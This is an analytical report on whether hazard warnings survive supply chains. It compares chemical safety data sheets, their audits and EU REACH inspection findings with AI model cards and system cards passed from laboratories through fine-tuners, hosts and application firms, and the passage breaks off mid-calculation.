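# Does hazard information about AI models survive the supply chain?

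## How hazard information travels, for chemicals and for AI models

Hazard information describes how a substance or an AI model can cause harm, under what conditions, and what precautions to take. The maker of a product usually knows the most about its dangers, but there are often several firms between the maker and the people exposed to those dangers. The maker's knowledge has to pass through all of these firms to protect those people.

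In a hypothetical supply chain, a laboratory releases a language model with a document describing its weaknesses, including a warning that it invents drug doses for small children. A second firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new data, here conversations between doctors and patients. A hosting service quantizes the result, storing its numbers at lower precision so that it costs less to run, and rents out access. An application firm builds a symptom checker on the rented model, and a father uses it to ask about his daughter's fever. He has never heard of the laboratory, so whether he sees its warning depends on the three companies in between.

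The chemical supply chain is older than the one for AI models. For example, a manufacturer makes a solvent whose vapour can knock a person out in a closed room. A formulator blends it into a paint stripper, a distributor sells the stripper, and a worker at a small renovation firm opens the tin in a windowless bathroom.

Real AI supply chains have much the same roles. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes model providers, intermediaries that fine-tune or deploy models, firms that face the user, and the users themselves, who often have "limited visibility into upstream processes". Upstream means nearer to the original maker, and downstream means nearer to the final user. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 model developers and uses public documents to identify the relationships among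 about 9,700 organisations. The resulting network has loops, with one firm often holding several roles and data from users flowing back to improve the models upstream.

Hazard communication also depends on information flowing back to suppliers. ECHA, the European Union's chemicals agency, asks firms that use chemicals to tell their suppliers how they use them, because suppliers need to know this to describe safe conditions of use. The simple one-way chain is still enough for following a single warning.

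### What the documents contain and who writes them

A safety data sheet is the standard document a supplier gives its customers about a chemical's hazards. Older sources call it a material safety data sheet. It has sixteen sections in a fixed order, and OSHA's *Hazard Communication Safety Data Sheets* (2024), a summary card from the US workplace-safety regulator, lists the contents of each. Section 2 covers hazards and Section 3 lists ingredients. Sections 4 to 6 are for emergencies (first aid, fire, spills), and Sections 7 and 8 cover handling, storage, exposure limits and protective equipment. Sections 9 to 11 cover physical properties, reactivity and toxicology, and Sections 12 to 15 cover ecology, disposal, transport and regulation. Section 16 includes the date of the last revision.

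The first supplier to put a substance on the market in the European Union drafts its safety data sheet. According to ECHA's *Guidance on the compilation of safety data sheets* (2020), a "competent person" has to prepare the sheet, though the law sets no exam for competence, and one person very rarely knows all the fields it covers. Each later supplier draws on the sheet it received, checks it, adds what its own customers need, and is responsible for the contents even if somebody else wrote them. The author may not leave any subsection blank and has to state where data are missing. US rules divide the work similarly. OSHA requires manufacturers and importers to classify hazards, distributors to pass on the information, and employers to inform their workers.

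A safety data sheet can omit a hazard even when the supplier has followed every rule. Suppliers classify their products by the criteria of the Globally Harmonized System, which the United Nations (2024) designed to permit self-classification and to work from existing data. It does not require new tests, so a sheet may leave out a hazard because nobody has looked for it. The European sheet also addresses the employer, who has to turn it into instructions for the worker. For the worker using paint stripper in a bathroom, that last step happens outside the sheet.

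Model cards are newer and much less strict. A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its uses, performance, limitations and risks. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, after researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face-recognition and other systems already in use. They wanted whoever releases a model to write one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

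Much of the hazard information in such a card appears under out-of-scope uses, an entry that Mitchell and colleagues modelled on warning labels for food and toys. One of their samples reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). More appears in the test results, which they wanted developers to report separately for different groups of people so that an average would not hide a high error rate for, say, darker-skinned women. They offered the sections as suggestions and let companies withhold proprietary details. Their list includes the model's version but not its parent, the model from which a developer made it. This omission mattered little for their two examples, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, but a fine-tuner's customer cannot look up the original warnings without knowing the model's lineage, the chain of parents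 from which it descends.

A system card is a longer report on a model's safety tests and observed behaviour, written by the laboratory that sells the model, usually a large one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 describes the tests the company ran before release, area by area. These reports are far longer than the one or two pages first proposed. The card for two sister models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose author acknowledges skipping parts of the card. Some laboratories also publish a digest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra opens with the main hazard, which is that the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

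These documents have no settled name. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological misuse, treats "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as names for one kind of report. It also finds little consistency in the details that companies give about their tests. A buyer of paint stripper can look up gloves in Section 8 of any supplier's safety data sheet, whereas a fine-tuner who wants to know about drug doses has to search for the information.

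### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a potential to cause harm. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm. In *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment gives the example of a zoo tiger, which could maul a visitor but poses a low risk while it stays in its enclosure. The institute adds that disciplines define both words differently. For chemicals, the United Nations uses the formula hazard × exposure = risk.

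In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction between hazard and risk to language models. They treat a model's behaviour as the hazard and argue that the risk depends on the application and its audience. For example, a tendency to produce false statements may be a high risk when people ask about politics but a low one when they want help writing a story.

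The same warning can describe very different risks, depending on how a model is used. Invented drug doses are mostly harmless in a tool for novelists, but not in one for doctors. The laboratory can document the model's tendency to invent doses, but it cannot foresee every product built on the model. Chemical suppliers have the same limit, and ECHA acknowledges that a data sheet usually cannot cover the particular workplace where a product is used. For some substances, the supplier must attach an exposure scenario, an annex that sets out the conditions for safe use. Derczynski and colleagues propose something similar for AI, a separate card for each risk that records who could be harmed, how, and what must happen before the harm can occur.

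Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two forms. Fable comes with classifiers, filters that block certain requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In chemical safety terms, the filters reduce exposure but don't change the hazard. A customer who can only buy the filtered form might reasonably count the filters as part of the product. Either way, that customer needs to know which form a given test result describes.

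### Five conditions for survival

To help the father with the feverish daughter, the laboratory's information must first be right at the source. The laboratory may never have tested doses for children, or may have tested them badly. Hazard information that was wrong or missing when first written is a source error, and careful copying further down the supply chain won't fix it.

Firms along the supply chain also have to pass the information on. The fine-tuner may write a new model card that keeps nothing from the old one, and the hosting service may display only price and speed. A transmission loss occurs when the information was correct at the source but a later firm drops it, alters it or fails to forward it.

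The information must then still describe the product, which has changed on the way. Suppose the laboratory correctly states on its card that the model refuses to recommend prescription drugs, and the fine-tuner copies the statement exactly. If the extra training has weakened the refusals, the statement is now false. Formulators of chemicals meet this problem with every mixture, but they have rules to help them. Under the European rules that ECHA explains, for instance, a supplier must provide a data sheet on request for a mixture with as little as 0.1 per cent of a Category 2 (suspected) carcinogen. The comparison between chemicals and models is weakest here, because fine-tuners have no comparable table of thresholds.

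A document can need updating even when the product has not changed, because people have learned more about it. European suppliers must revise a sheet "without delay" when new hazard information appears. Some AI laboratories revise their cards quickly too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and two days later the company corrected small source errors in several figures, which were labelled Mythos instead of Fable. A firm that had copied the figures on 10 June would still have the wrong name on them. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its card for GPT-6 Astra in late September, a few weeks after release, to cover a new line of always-on agents that run on the model. Staleness is a document's failure to reflect a later change in the product or in what people know about it, so the term covers both this condition and the previous one.

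Last, the recipient has to understand the information and act on it. A correct and current warning can arrive and still have no effect, which is a different failure from a source error or a transmission loss. The United Nations made comprehension by workers and consumers an agreed principle of its chemical system, and it expects employers to supplement labels and safety data sheets with training. ECHA goes further and advises workplace users to judge whether a sheet is consistent and reliable, and to contact the supplier when it is inadequate or when two suppliers disagree. A small renovation firm would find this difficult, and the father probably could not do it at all.

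### A worked example with invented figures

Losses at each step compound, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 85 per cent of warnings are right at the source, and firms pass on 90 per cent of those. Of the warnings passed on, 80 per cent still describe the changed product, and 90 per cent of these are up to date. If recipients understand and use 70 per cent of those, about 39 per cent of the original warnings meet every condition.

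0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.39

Fewer than four warnings in ten survive, although no single step loses more than three in ten. The example assumes only one handover, but there are four between the laboratory and the father. If 90 per cent of warnings survive each handover, the second factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the overall share that survives falls from 0.39 to 0.28.

The multiplication is only valid if each figure is conditional on the ones before it. Writing A to E for the five conditions in order, the share that survives is

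P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C) × P(E given A, B, C and D)

Studies seldom report figures of this kind. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 warnings, 850 are right, and firms pass on 765 of the right ones but only 45 of the 150 wrong ones, perhaps because careful firms buy from careful suppliers. A researcher who counts how many warnings are passed on, without checking their accuracy, will find a rate of 81 per cent. Multiplying this by the 85 per cent that are right gives 69 per cent, but the true share of warnings that are both right and passed on is 76.5 per cent. Multiplying can also overstate the true share. If the most accurate documents are also the longest, for example, people may read them less than other documents.

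One could conclude very little from five percentages taken from five unrelated studies. If the invented figures were separate rates, each measured across all warnings, the share of warnings that meets every condition could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if no warning fails more than one condition, to 70 per cent, if the failures overlap as much as possible.

The 0.39 is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate. It also leaves out the possibility that someone corrects an error or bypasses the intermediaries. A formulator may correct a mistake in the manufacturer's sheet. An application firm that knows which model it is renting may find the laboratory's original card online, although Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI supply chains often come with little disclosure of such dependencies.

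### Which studies can measure which condition

No single research design covers all five conditions. Each of them calls for a different comparison.

| Condition | What researchers have to compare | Designs that can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the source | The document with independent knowledge of the hazard | Document audits that check accuracy |
| Handed on | Documents at one level of the chain with those at the next | Inspections at several levels, comparisons of parent and derived models' cards, experiments in which people relay a warning |
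| Still true of the changed product | The inherited statement with the product's present behaviour | Fresh tests of parent and derived models |
| Updated | Dates of revision with dates of new findings | Audits of dated versions, inspections |
| Understood and used | What readers know and do with the document and without it | Experiments, and less reliably surveys |

Researchers can easily check whether a document has an entry under each heading, but readers can easily mistake this for a check of accuracy. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. The lists it examined were generated by software for models on Hugging Face, a large public repository. They were valid in form but often lacked information on limitations and safety risks.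 Even when a field is filled in, the statement may be false, or true but about something else. For example, the risk sections of model cards mostly cover technical limits of the data and the model, according to earlier research cited in *RiskRAG* (2025).

Studies that look only at the end of the chain cannot show where an error began. An inspector who finds a wrong sheet in a workshop cannot tell from it whether the manufacturer or the distributor made the mistake. To separate source error from transmission loss, the inspector also needs the upstream document and some independent knowledge of the hazard. Case studies sometimes have both, because investigators or courts have collected documents from every firm involved. These studies can show where a particular warning was lost, but not how often warnings are lost at that point.

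## Audits of chemical safety data sheets against known hazards

The most direct way to check safety data sheets is to compare them with a more reliable source. An auditor collects a sample of sheets, looks up each chemical in reference works or on an official list of hazards, and counts the omissions and errors. For example, toxicologists agree that benzene causes cancer, so a missing cancer warning on a benzene sheet counts as an error.

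The number of safety data sheets that fail an audit depends heavily on which source the auditor trusts and how strict the comparison is. One auditor may check only for the most serious hazards, while another may fail a sheet for a single missing hazard code. Percentages from different audits therefore measure different things, and an average of them would mean very little.

### Early audits in the United States

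Kolp, Williams and Burtan (1995) evaluated 150 sheets in *Assessment of the accuracy of material safety data sheets*. An occupational physician and an industrial hygienist (a specialist in workplace exposures) reviewed each sheet. They noted the hazardous ingredients it listed, then checked its information on those ingredients' health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits against standard references.

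OSHA had commissioned the work and published the full results in *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004). Information on health effects was accurate in 37 per cent of the sheets, compared with 47 per cent for protective equipment, 47 per cent for exposure limits and 76 per cent for first aid. Eleven per cent of the sheets were accurate in all four areas. If the four kinds of error had been independent, the figure would have been about 6 per cent (0.37 × 0.76 × 0.47 × 0.47), so accurate sections tended to occur together, presumably because some suppliers took more care than others.

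The reviewers' overall verdict was better than the 11 per cent suggests. They rated only 10 per cent of the sheets inaccurate, and 51 per cent either accurate or a mixture of accurate and partly accurate. Sheets from 1988 to 1990 also appeared better than older ones. *Hazard Communication*, a literature review for OSHA by Sattler, Lippy and Jordan (1997), reports that the 150 sheets were selected at random and that their information on chronic effects was often wrong or less complete than that on acute effects. This is unfortunate because a worker can notice a burn without a data sheet, but can't notice a cancer that will appear in twenty years.

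Other early audits covered one or two substances each. In one that OSHA summarises, researchers examined 678 sheets for lead and ethylene glycol ethers, which can damage reproduction, and 421 of them (62 per cent) did not mention reproductive effects. In another, researchers examined sheets from 30 manufacturers of toluene diisocyanate, which causes asthma, and only half of the manufacturers listed asthma. OSHA said it would have accepted several of the others, which used the term in the US rules, "allergic respiratory sensitization". The researchers doubted that readers would recognise this as asthma. Both positions are reasonable, since OSHA focused on whether the sheets complied with the rules and the researchers on whether they would warn anyone.

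The reviewers' strictness matters just as much. A later study for OSHA, completed in 1999, compared the first-aid sections of 56 sheets with established references and found at least minor inaccuracies in nearly all of them. Some sheets recommended vomiting after swallowing a chemical when that was the wrong treatment. A few years earlier, Kolp and colleagues had passed 76 per cent of sheets on first aid. A higher standard in the second review explains the difference far more plausibly than a sharp decline in the advice.

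OSHA concluded in 2004 that nobody had done a comprehensive study and that the evidence was no more than "anecdotal". That is a fair reason not to quote any of these figures as a national error rate, but "anecdotal" seems too dismissive of a random sample of 150 sheets. OSHA was also partly responsible for the lack of better evidence. In *Occupational Safety & Health* (1991), the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, had found that OSHA rarely reviewed the hazard evaluations of manufacturers and importers.

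Nicol, Hurrell and colleagues (2008) reviewed 24 peer-reviewed studies, selected from 280 articles, in *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets*. They found that the sheets' accuracy and completeness were "relatively poor", and that comprehension and use were little better. Two reviewers coded each study independently. The studies ranged from laboratory analyses to interviews and spanned more than 15 years, so the review gives a qualitative assessment and no pooled error rate.

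Most of the studies in the review found evidence that sheets omitted some of a product's chemicals, including some serious sensitisers (substances that cause allergies) and carcinogens. An audit like that of Kolp and colleagues would miss these omissions because the reviewers started from what was listed on the sheet and could check only those ingredients' hazards. Their figures are therefore too favourable for products with undeclared ingredients.

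### The BlueGreen Alliance and Clearya audit

The BlueGreen Alliance, an American coalition of labour unions and environmental groups, worked with the software firm Clearya to automate the work that Kolp and colleagues had done by hand. Their audit came out around the start of 2023, and the trade publication Chemical Processing covered the results in *Safety Data Sheets Come Up Short* (2023).

For BlueGreen Alliance's *The Study*, auditors selected 100 chemicals that official bodies classify as causing cancer, genetic mutations or harm to reproduction, with at least three bodies agreeing on the hazards of each. The bodies included the European Union, the US National Toxicology Program, Japan's classification institute and the state of California. The auditors then dropped chemicals with annual US production and imports below about a million pounds, those with fewer than 30 active English-language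 sheets in a large database, and those that specialists considered little used. This left 34 chemicals and 655 sheets. Clearya's software extracted the text of each sheet and looked for hazards that were missing or understated, such as a known hazard that the supplier had described only as suspected.

The selection rules produced easy cases, because suppliers were writing about common chemicals whose worst effects several governments had already put on public lists. But every chemical in the sample also had at least one grave hazard that a supplier could omit, while most products have none. For both reasons, the results are weak evidence of the error rate across all safety data sheets.

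The auditors found inaccurate hazard warnings on 30 per cent of the sheets. The table shows the share of sheets that omitted each hazard from Section 2, where a reader would look first. The organ damage figure for all sheets also includes inaccurate warnings.

| Hazard | All sheets | United States | Europe | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 15% of 512 | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| Harm to reproduction | 21% of 372 | 22% | 10% | 27% |
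| Damage to specific organs | 13% of 278 | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| Genetic mutations | 9% of 172 | 7% | not given | 11% |

The percentages in the first column come to about 205 failures, and 30 per cent of 655 is about 195 faulty sheets, so the typical faulty sheet probably missed one hazard and listed the rest. Some were much worse. A sheet for vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen, listed irritation of the skin, eyes and airways but not cancer. One for benzene listed irritation and general harmfulness but omitted cancer, mutations and organ damage. BlueGreen Alliance had included benzene to see whether errors also occur where the evidence is extensive. They do, so gaps in toxicology cannot be the only cause of faulty sheets.

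Of the 289 producers in the sample, 97 had issued at least one inaccurate sheet. Among the 33 producers with five or more sheets, an average of 26 per cent of a producer's sheets were inaccurate, and the worst producer had errors on all six of its sheets.

OSHA had attributed much of the unevenness in the sheets' quality to the people who write them, since large manufacturers often employ teams of specialists and small ones often cannot. The auditors therefore looked separately at 34 sheets from 3M, BASF and Covestro. Of the 30 sheets for chemicals that harm reproduction, seven (23 per cent) lacked that warning, about the same share as in the whole sample. Thirty sheets are too few to show that company size makes no difference, but the result suggests that the problem is not confined to small firms.

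European sheets did better than the others on all three hazards for which there was a European figure. This may be because the EU keeps a list of official classifications that suppliers must put on their sheets, which leaves them less to decide for themselves. The auditors did not test this explanation, and the regional groups may also have contained different mixes of chemicals.

The warning about reproductive harm offers the closest thing to a comparison over time. It was missing from 62 per cent of the sheets in the early audit of lead and glycol ethers, and from 21 per cent in this one. Suppliers may well have improved, but the audits covered different substances, and two figures are too few to establish a trend.

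Both organisations had an interest in finding errors. BlueGreen Alliance's *Obstructing the Right to Know* uses the results to urge OSHA to enforce its rule that sheets must reflect the scientific evidence. Clearya was demonstrating its own software, which reads PDFs and can miss a warning that is on the page. The account of the method gives no error rate. But the criteria are public and came from governments, and anyone can check a missing cancer warning against the sheet itself. The larger omission rates are probably about right, but differences of two or three percentage points between regions are less reliable.

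### Cleaning products in Britain and Sweden

Academic researchers have since audited sheets for cleaning products. In *Inconsistent health hazard information across safety data sheets*, Lee, Povey and colleagues (2024) examined the sheets for 473 products in the catalogue of the National Health Service in England and Wales. They compared the hazard codes for each ingredient with the EU's official list. If an ingredient was not on the list, they compared the sheets with one another.

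The sheets named 229 substances, of which 64 were on the official list. For 25 of those 64, at least one sheet lacked an official hazard code. Three substances that the EU classifies as irritating to the airways did not have the code for that hazard on any sheet. The best result was for the four respiratory sensitisers in the sample, which can cause asthma. Every sheet that listed one included the warning.

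Some of these errors matter less than the count implies. Sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, has two official codes in the audit, one for severe skin burns and eye damage and one for serious eye damage. Seven of the 11 sheets lacked at least one of these codes. A sheet with only the first code would fail the audit, but its reader would still know to protect skin and eyes. Glutaraldehyde, a disinfectant, was one of the three substances without an irritation code, but its suppliers had labelled it a respiratory sensitiser, the more serious warning.

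Comparing sheets with each other avoids this problem because it needs no official list. Lee and colleagues found 109 unlisted substances on more than one sheet, and the hazard codes for 31 of them differed between sheets. A hospital that changes its brand of floor cleaner could therefore receive a different warning about the same ingredient. Agreement between sheets proves less than disagreement, however, because all the suppliers may have made the same mistake.

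Erfani, Vilela and colleagues (2023), in *Safety data sheets as an information pathway on hazards*, built a similar database for Sweden, with 504 sheets for cleaning agents and 351 declared ingredients. They focused on asthma and skin allergy, and checked each ingredient against the official list, the classifications that companies had notified to the authorities, and three further sources on allergic effects. Using the additional sources was a sensible precaution, because an official list can lag behind the science.

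### How the benchmark changes the result

The measured accuracy of a safety data sheet can depend heavily on the source used to check it. In *Evaluation of the completeness and accuracy of 42 safety data sheets*, Hidayat, Andella and Tejamaya (2021) compared the hazard and ingredient sections of sheets that companies had submitted to an Indonesian government database with two official sources, one European and one Japanese. They found 21 of the 42 sheets accurate against the European source, but only four against the Japanese one.

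Both comparisons used the same sheets. Hidayat and colleagues attribute the gap to the rules behind the lists, since Indonesia still followed the fourth edition of the United Nations classification system and Japan had moved to the sixth. If they are right, many of the 38 sheets that failed the comparison with the Japanese list may have been correct under the law that applied to them. The scoring was also strict, since a sheet failed if any one of five items did not match. The sample was small and not random, so neither figure describes Indonesian sheets in general.

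In the same study, all 42 sheets had a complete hazard section, including the classification, pictograms and precautions, but half of the sheets were inaccurate even by the more lenient of the two standards. The toxicology sections were incomplete, and no sheet had the required information on routes of exposure or symptoms.

### Nanomaterials and borrowed data

The extremely small particles in a nanomaterial can behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same substance. *NanoSafe III* (Buitrago, Novello and colleagues, 2021) cites studies suggesting that carbon black, for instance, is more reactive and more toxic in nano form than in bulk. It adds that suppliers often base a nanomaterial's data sheet on the bulk material without adjusting it.

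For *National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials*, Kim and Yu (2016) collected 125 safety data sheets from 31 workplaces in South Korea. Only four sheets (3.2 per cent) stated that the product was a nanomaterial. Of 85 sheets for six nanomaterials with published evidence of harm, such as silver and carbon nanotubes, 64 had no information on those health hazards. None of the 18 sheets for carbon nanotubes or titanium dioxide included the exposure limits that a US government institute had recommended for the nano form. Many sheets were indistinguishable from those for the bulk material.

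Even so, 108 of the 125 sheets that Kim and Yu assessed had no blank headings, and 111 followed the prescribed format. But 48 had not been revised for more than three years. Kim and Yu applied an international guideline for nanomaterial sheets, which one of them had helped to develop after an earlier audit of 97 sheets found similar problems. The guideline is not law, so a supplier could fall short of it without breaking any rule. Still, other evaluators reached a comparable result with their own scoring system. Buitrago and colleagues report that Eastlake and colleagues rated 36 per cent of 67 sheets unreliable on nano-specific information and another 36 per cent only partly reliable.

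For some of these materials, the supplier had little other information to use. Kim and Yu cite a Nordic review of 30 sheets from 2007, which concluded that the scientific literature did not yet contain enough data to complete them. By the time of the Korean survey in 2014, lack of data was a weaker excuse, at least for the six materials with published evidence.

Copied hazard statements may be correct for coarse titanium dioxide, but a supplier who attaches them to a nanoparticle powder misinforms the customer, even though the copy is accurate.

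### What an audit cannot locate

Audits of safety data sheets rarely show whether an error was in the original sheet or was introduced later in the supply chain. If a sheet for vinyl chloride lacks a cancer warning, the manufacturer may have omitted it, or a reseller may have dropped it while copying the text into its own template.

For five substances, including isopropyl alcohol and sodium hydroxide, Lee and colleagues found suppliers that included an official hazard code on one sheet but left it off another. These suppliers evidently had access to the right information, so the omissions more likely came from poor control of their own documents or from different sheets supplied by the firms they buy from. Lee and colleagues also suggest that some suppliers may leave hazards out on purpose to make a product look safer. They cannot test this with their data, and a supplier with that motive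 would have little reason to include the code on its other sheets.

Sometimes, by contrast, most suppliers omit the same hazard. In the BlueGreen Alliance audit, 15 of 20 sheets for 1,3-butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, lacked the warning about reproductive harm, and 16 of 28 sheets for the plasticiser DEHP lacked the cancer warning. This many firms probably did not make the same mistake independently. They may have copied from a common source that was wrong, or they may have interpreted the evidence differently from the bodies on the auditors' list. To find out which, a researcher would need the sheets that each firm received from its own supplier, which inspectors can request.

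## Inspections at successive levels of the chemical supply chain

Inspectors can see what happens to hazard information between one firm and the next by comparing the safety data sheet a firm received with the one it sends to its customers. National authorities in Europe have coordinated such inspections since about 2010 through projects called REACH-EN-FORCE (REF), which ECHA supports and whose results it publishes. REF-5 is the most informative here because its inspectors visited the firms that register chemicals, the firms that pass them on and the firms that use them, and recorded results separately for each level.

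### Duties at each level

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to register the substances they make or import. For a hazardous substance in quantities of ten tonnes a year or more, the registrant must also write a chemical safety report, which assesses each use and works out the conditions that make it safe. Customers receive these conditions as exposure scenarios attached to the safety data sheet, which is then called an extended safety data sheet.

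Every supplier of a hazardous substance or mixture must provide a safety data sheet in an official language of the country where it sells the product. The supplier must revise the sheet without delay when new information about hazards or precautions emerges, or when the authorities restrict the substance or decide whether to authorise it. It must then send the new version to everyone who bought the product in the previous 12 months.

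A company that learns of a new hazard, or has reason to doubt the recommended precautions, must also pass that information back up the chain to its supplier. Employers have to give workers access to the information, and companies must keep it for ten years after they stop supplying or using a substance.

In the US, OSHA gives whoever prepares a sheet three months to add significant new information about a hazard or how to protect against it, and customers receive the revised sheet with their next shipment. A workshop that buys one drum and never reorders would therefore never receive the revision, whereas a European supplier would have to send it if the workshop had bought the drum within the past year. OSHA's fixed deadline is probably easier to enforce than the European requirement to update "without delay", but the US rule does not require customers to report new hazards to their suppliers.

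### What REF-5 found at each level

Inspectors in 29 countries visited 898 companies in 2017 for ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018). They inspected 302 as registrants, 270 as suppliers (mainly distributors and formulators) and 519 as users, counting some companies in more than one role. They could check up to five substances at each company, and checked 375 different substances in all.

Each country chose which companies to visit and how many. Poland reported 149 inspections and the United Kingdom one, so the results do not represent the European market, as ECHA warns. The inspectors checked whether safety information was present and whether documents agreed with each other, but not whether the advice was right.

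The table gives the main failure rates. The last column shows how many replies each rate is based on, since inspectors could skip some questions.

| Level | Shortfall | Rate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrants | Exposure scenario does not describe measures to protect workers | 8% | 285 |
| Registrants | Exposure scenario does not describe measures to protect the environment | 5% | 284 |
| Registrants | Advice on protecting workers differs between the main sheet and the exposure scenario | 10% | 257 |
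| Registrants and suppliers | Exposure scenario not sent with the sheet | 7% | 455 |
| Registrants and suppliers | Sheet not translated for customers in another country | 12% | 297 |
| Suppliers | Information from incoming sheets not used in the company's own | 3% | 256 |
| Suppliers | Ingredients' exposure scenarios not used in the sheet for a mixture | 7% | 183 |
| Users | No extended sheet received | 24% | 519 |
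| Users | Extended sheet received but not accessible to workers | 2% | 382 |

About 18 per cent of the companies had broken at least one rule. The inspectors recorded 296 infringements: 126 by registrants, 85 by suppliers and 85 by users. They visited far more users than suppliers, so the infringement rates differ even where the counts are equal. Per 100 inspections, there were about 42 infringements among registrants, 31 among suppliers and 16 among users. These rates do not show that registrants were the least careful, because registrants have more duties and the inspectors asked different questions at each level.

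Seven per cent of companies failed to send exposure scenarios, but 24 per cent of users had no extended sheet. Losses at successive handovers could explain the difference. If 7 per cent of extended sheets were lost at each of four handovers, about 25 per cent of users would end up without one (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25). REF-5 cannot confirm this, because the inspectors did not follow individual products down the chain, and the users without extended sheets may have bought from uninspected suppliers.

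Some of those users may also have received the information in another form. About 38 per cent of the substances checked were in mixtures, and 78 per cent of companies that made mixtures put the conditions for safe use in the main body of the data sheet, where a user who looked only for an annex would miss them. Of the users without exposure scenarios who answered a follow-up question, 93 per cent had received an ordinary data sheet. In about a tenth of the cases without an extended sheet, or roughly a dozen companies, workers had no information on safe use.

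Users rarely tried to recover what was missing. Among those without exposure scenarios, 92 per cent had not asked the supplier why.

### Faithful copies of faulty reports

Most of the information that registrants sent out matched their own safety reports. Inspectors compared the annexes of data sheets with 190 chemical safety reports and found that the exposure scenarios were exact copies in 63 per cent of cases. The advice on protecting workers and the environment was almost identical in 92 per cent. This is a good result for transmission, and REACH requires the documents to be consistent.

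The originals were often poor, however. While preparing material for the inspectors, ECHA staff examined 50 chemical safety reports for 42 substances, including 82 exposure scenarios. They found incorrect exposure estimates, models applied to situations they weren't designed for, missing scenarios, and precautions too vague to follow. ECHA concluded that these defects mostly passed straight into the data sheets.

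If a registrant underestimates how much vapour a worker inhales and recommends too little ventilation, every customer who receives an exact copy gets the same bad advice. An inspector who compares the copy with the original will find them consistent and record no infringement. Customers cannot remove the error by copying more carefully, because it is in the source.

It is much less certain how many sheets contain such errors. The 63 per cent comes from the inspections, while the list of defects comes from a separate, smaller exercise that ECHA describes as limited, so multiplying one by the other would not give a meaningful estimate. But the inspectors reported similar problems, so the 50 reports that ECHA's staff picked are unlikely to have been unusually bad.

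One complaint was that some exposure scenarios gave the effectiveness of ventilation as a percentage reduction in exposure. A small workshop can check that its extractor fan is running but can hardly measure whether the fan removes 90 per cent of a vapour. Inspectors also found sheets with one safe exposure level in the main text and a different one in the annex.

Copying everything can also make good advice hard to find. About 77 per cent of companies sent every customer the same annex, whatever the customer did with the substance. Nearly a third of the extended sheets contained between 11 and 50 exposure scenarios, and only 64 per cent of the sheets with several scenarios had a table of contents. A spray painter may need just one scenario out of 50, so a supplier would help more by selecting the relevant ones than by forwarding them all.

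### Information going back up the chain

Customers could correct many of these errors because they know what happens in their workplaces. Among the suppliers that answered, 18 per cent had found recommended precautions inappropriate or unnecessary, and nearly all had told the company that supplied them. That company did not respond in 11 per cent of cases, and 8 per cent of those that complained did not get an updated sheet. Another 14 per cent of suppliers had information that belonged on a sheet they had received, and about nine in ten of them had passed it on.

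These rates look very good, but the true rates may be worse. Each is based on only 35 to 45 companies, and a company that had not disclosed a hazard would have had to admit it to an inspector.

Companies were much less forthcoming about how they used the chemicals. In 43 per cent of cases, they had identified a use that the supplier's documents did not cover, and in 70 per cent of those cases they had not told the supplier. REACH allows companies to report such uses but does not require it, which probably explains much of the difference. Some companies may also prefer not to reveal what they make. When a use goes unreported, the registrant has no opportunity to assess it or write an exposure scenario for it.

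Ten per cent of the users that answered did not meet the conditions in the exposure scenarios they had received. Only one company had written its own safety report as a result. Four years after REF-5, TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, found a "lack of knowledge" about how well information on safe use travels up and down the chain. Inspections leave part of that gap open because they are better at recording what companies have on file than at showing why people ignore it. Surveys, such as a German one on the silicone chemical D4, can address that question.

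### Why the projects do not form a trend

Four of the REF projects produced a headline defect rate for data sheets.

| Project | Rate | What inspectors focused on |
|---|---|---|
| REF-1 | 17% | Manufacturers and importers, and their registration duties |
| REF-2 | 52% | Companies that make mixtures |
| REF-6 | 33% | Classification and labelling of mixtures |
| REF-11 | 35% | Sheets under new content rules that applied from 2023 |

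The sequence of 17, 52, 33 and 35 per cent does not suggest steady improvement or decline. REF-1 concentrated on companies at the top of the chain, where a sheet may cover a single substance. REF-2 moved on to formulators, who must combine information on several ingredients. A higher rate in REF-2 could equally reflect a more difficult task or poorer work.

The projects also counted different things. ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance* gives REF-2's 52 per cent as a share of companies, but ECHA staff later quoted it as a share of sheets. The difference is large, because the inspectors covered 1,181 companies and about 4,500 sheets, or 3.8 sheets per company, according to ECHA's *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*.

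Suppose that every company had 3.8 sheets, that one defective sheet was enough for a company to fail, and that defects were spread at random. If a share p of all sheets was defective, the share of companies that failed would be

1 − (1 − p)^3.8

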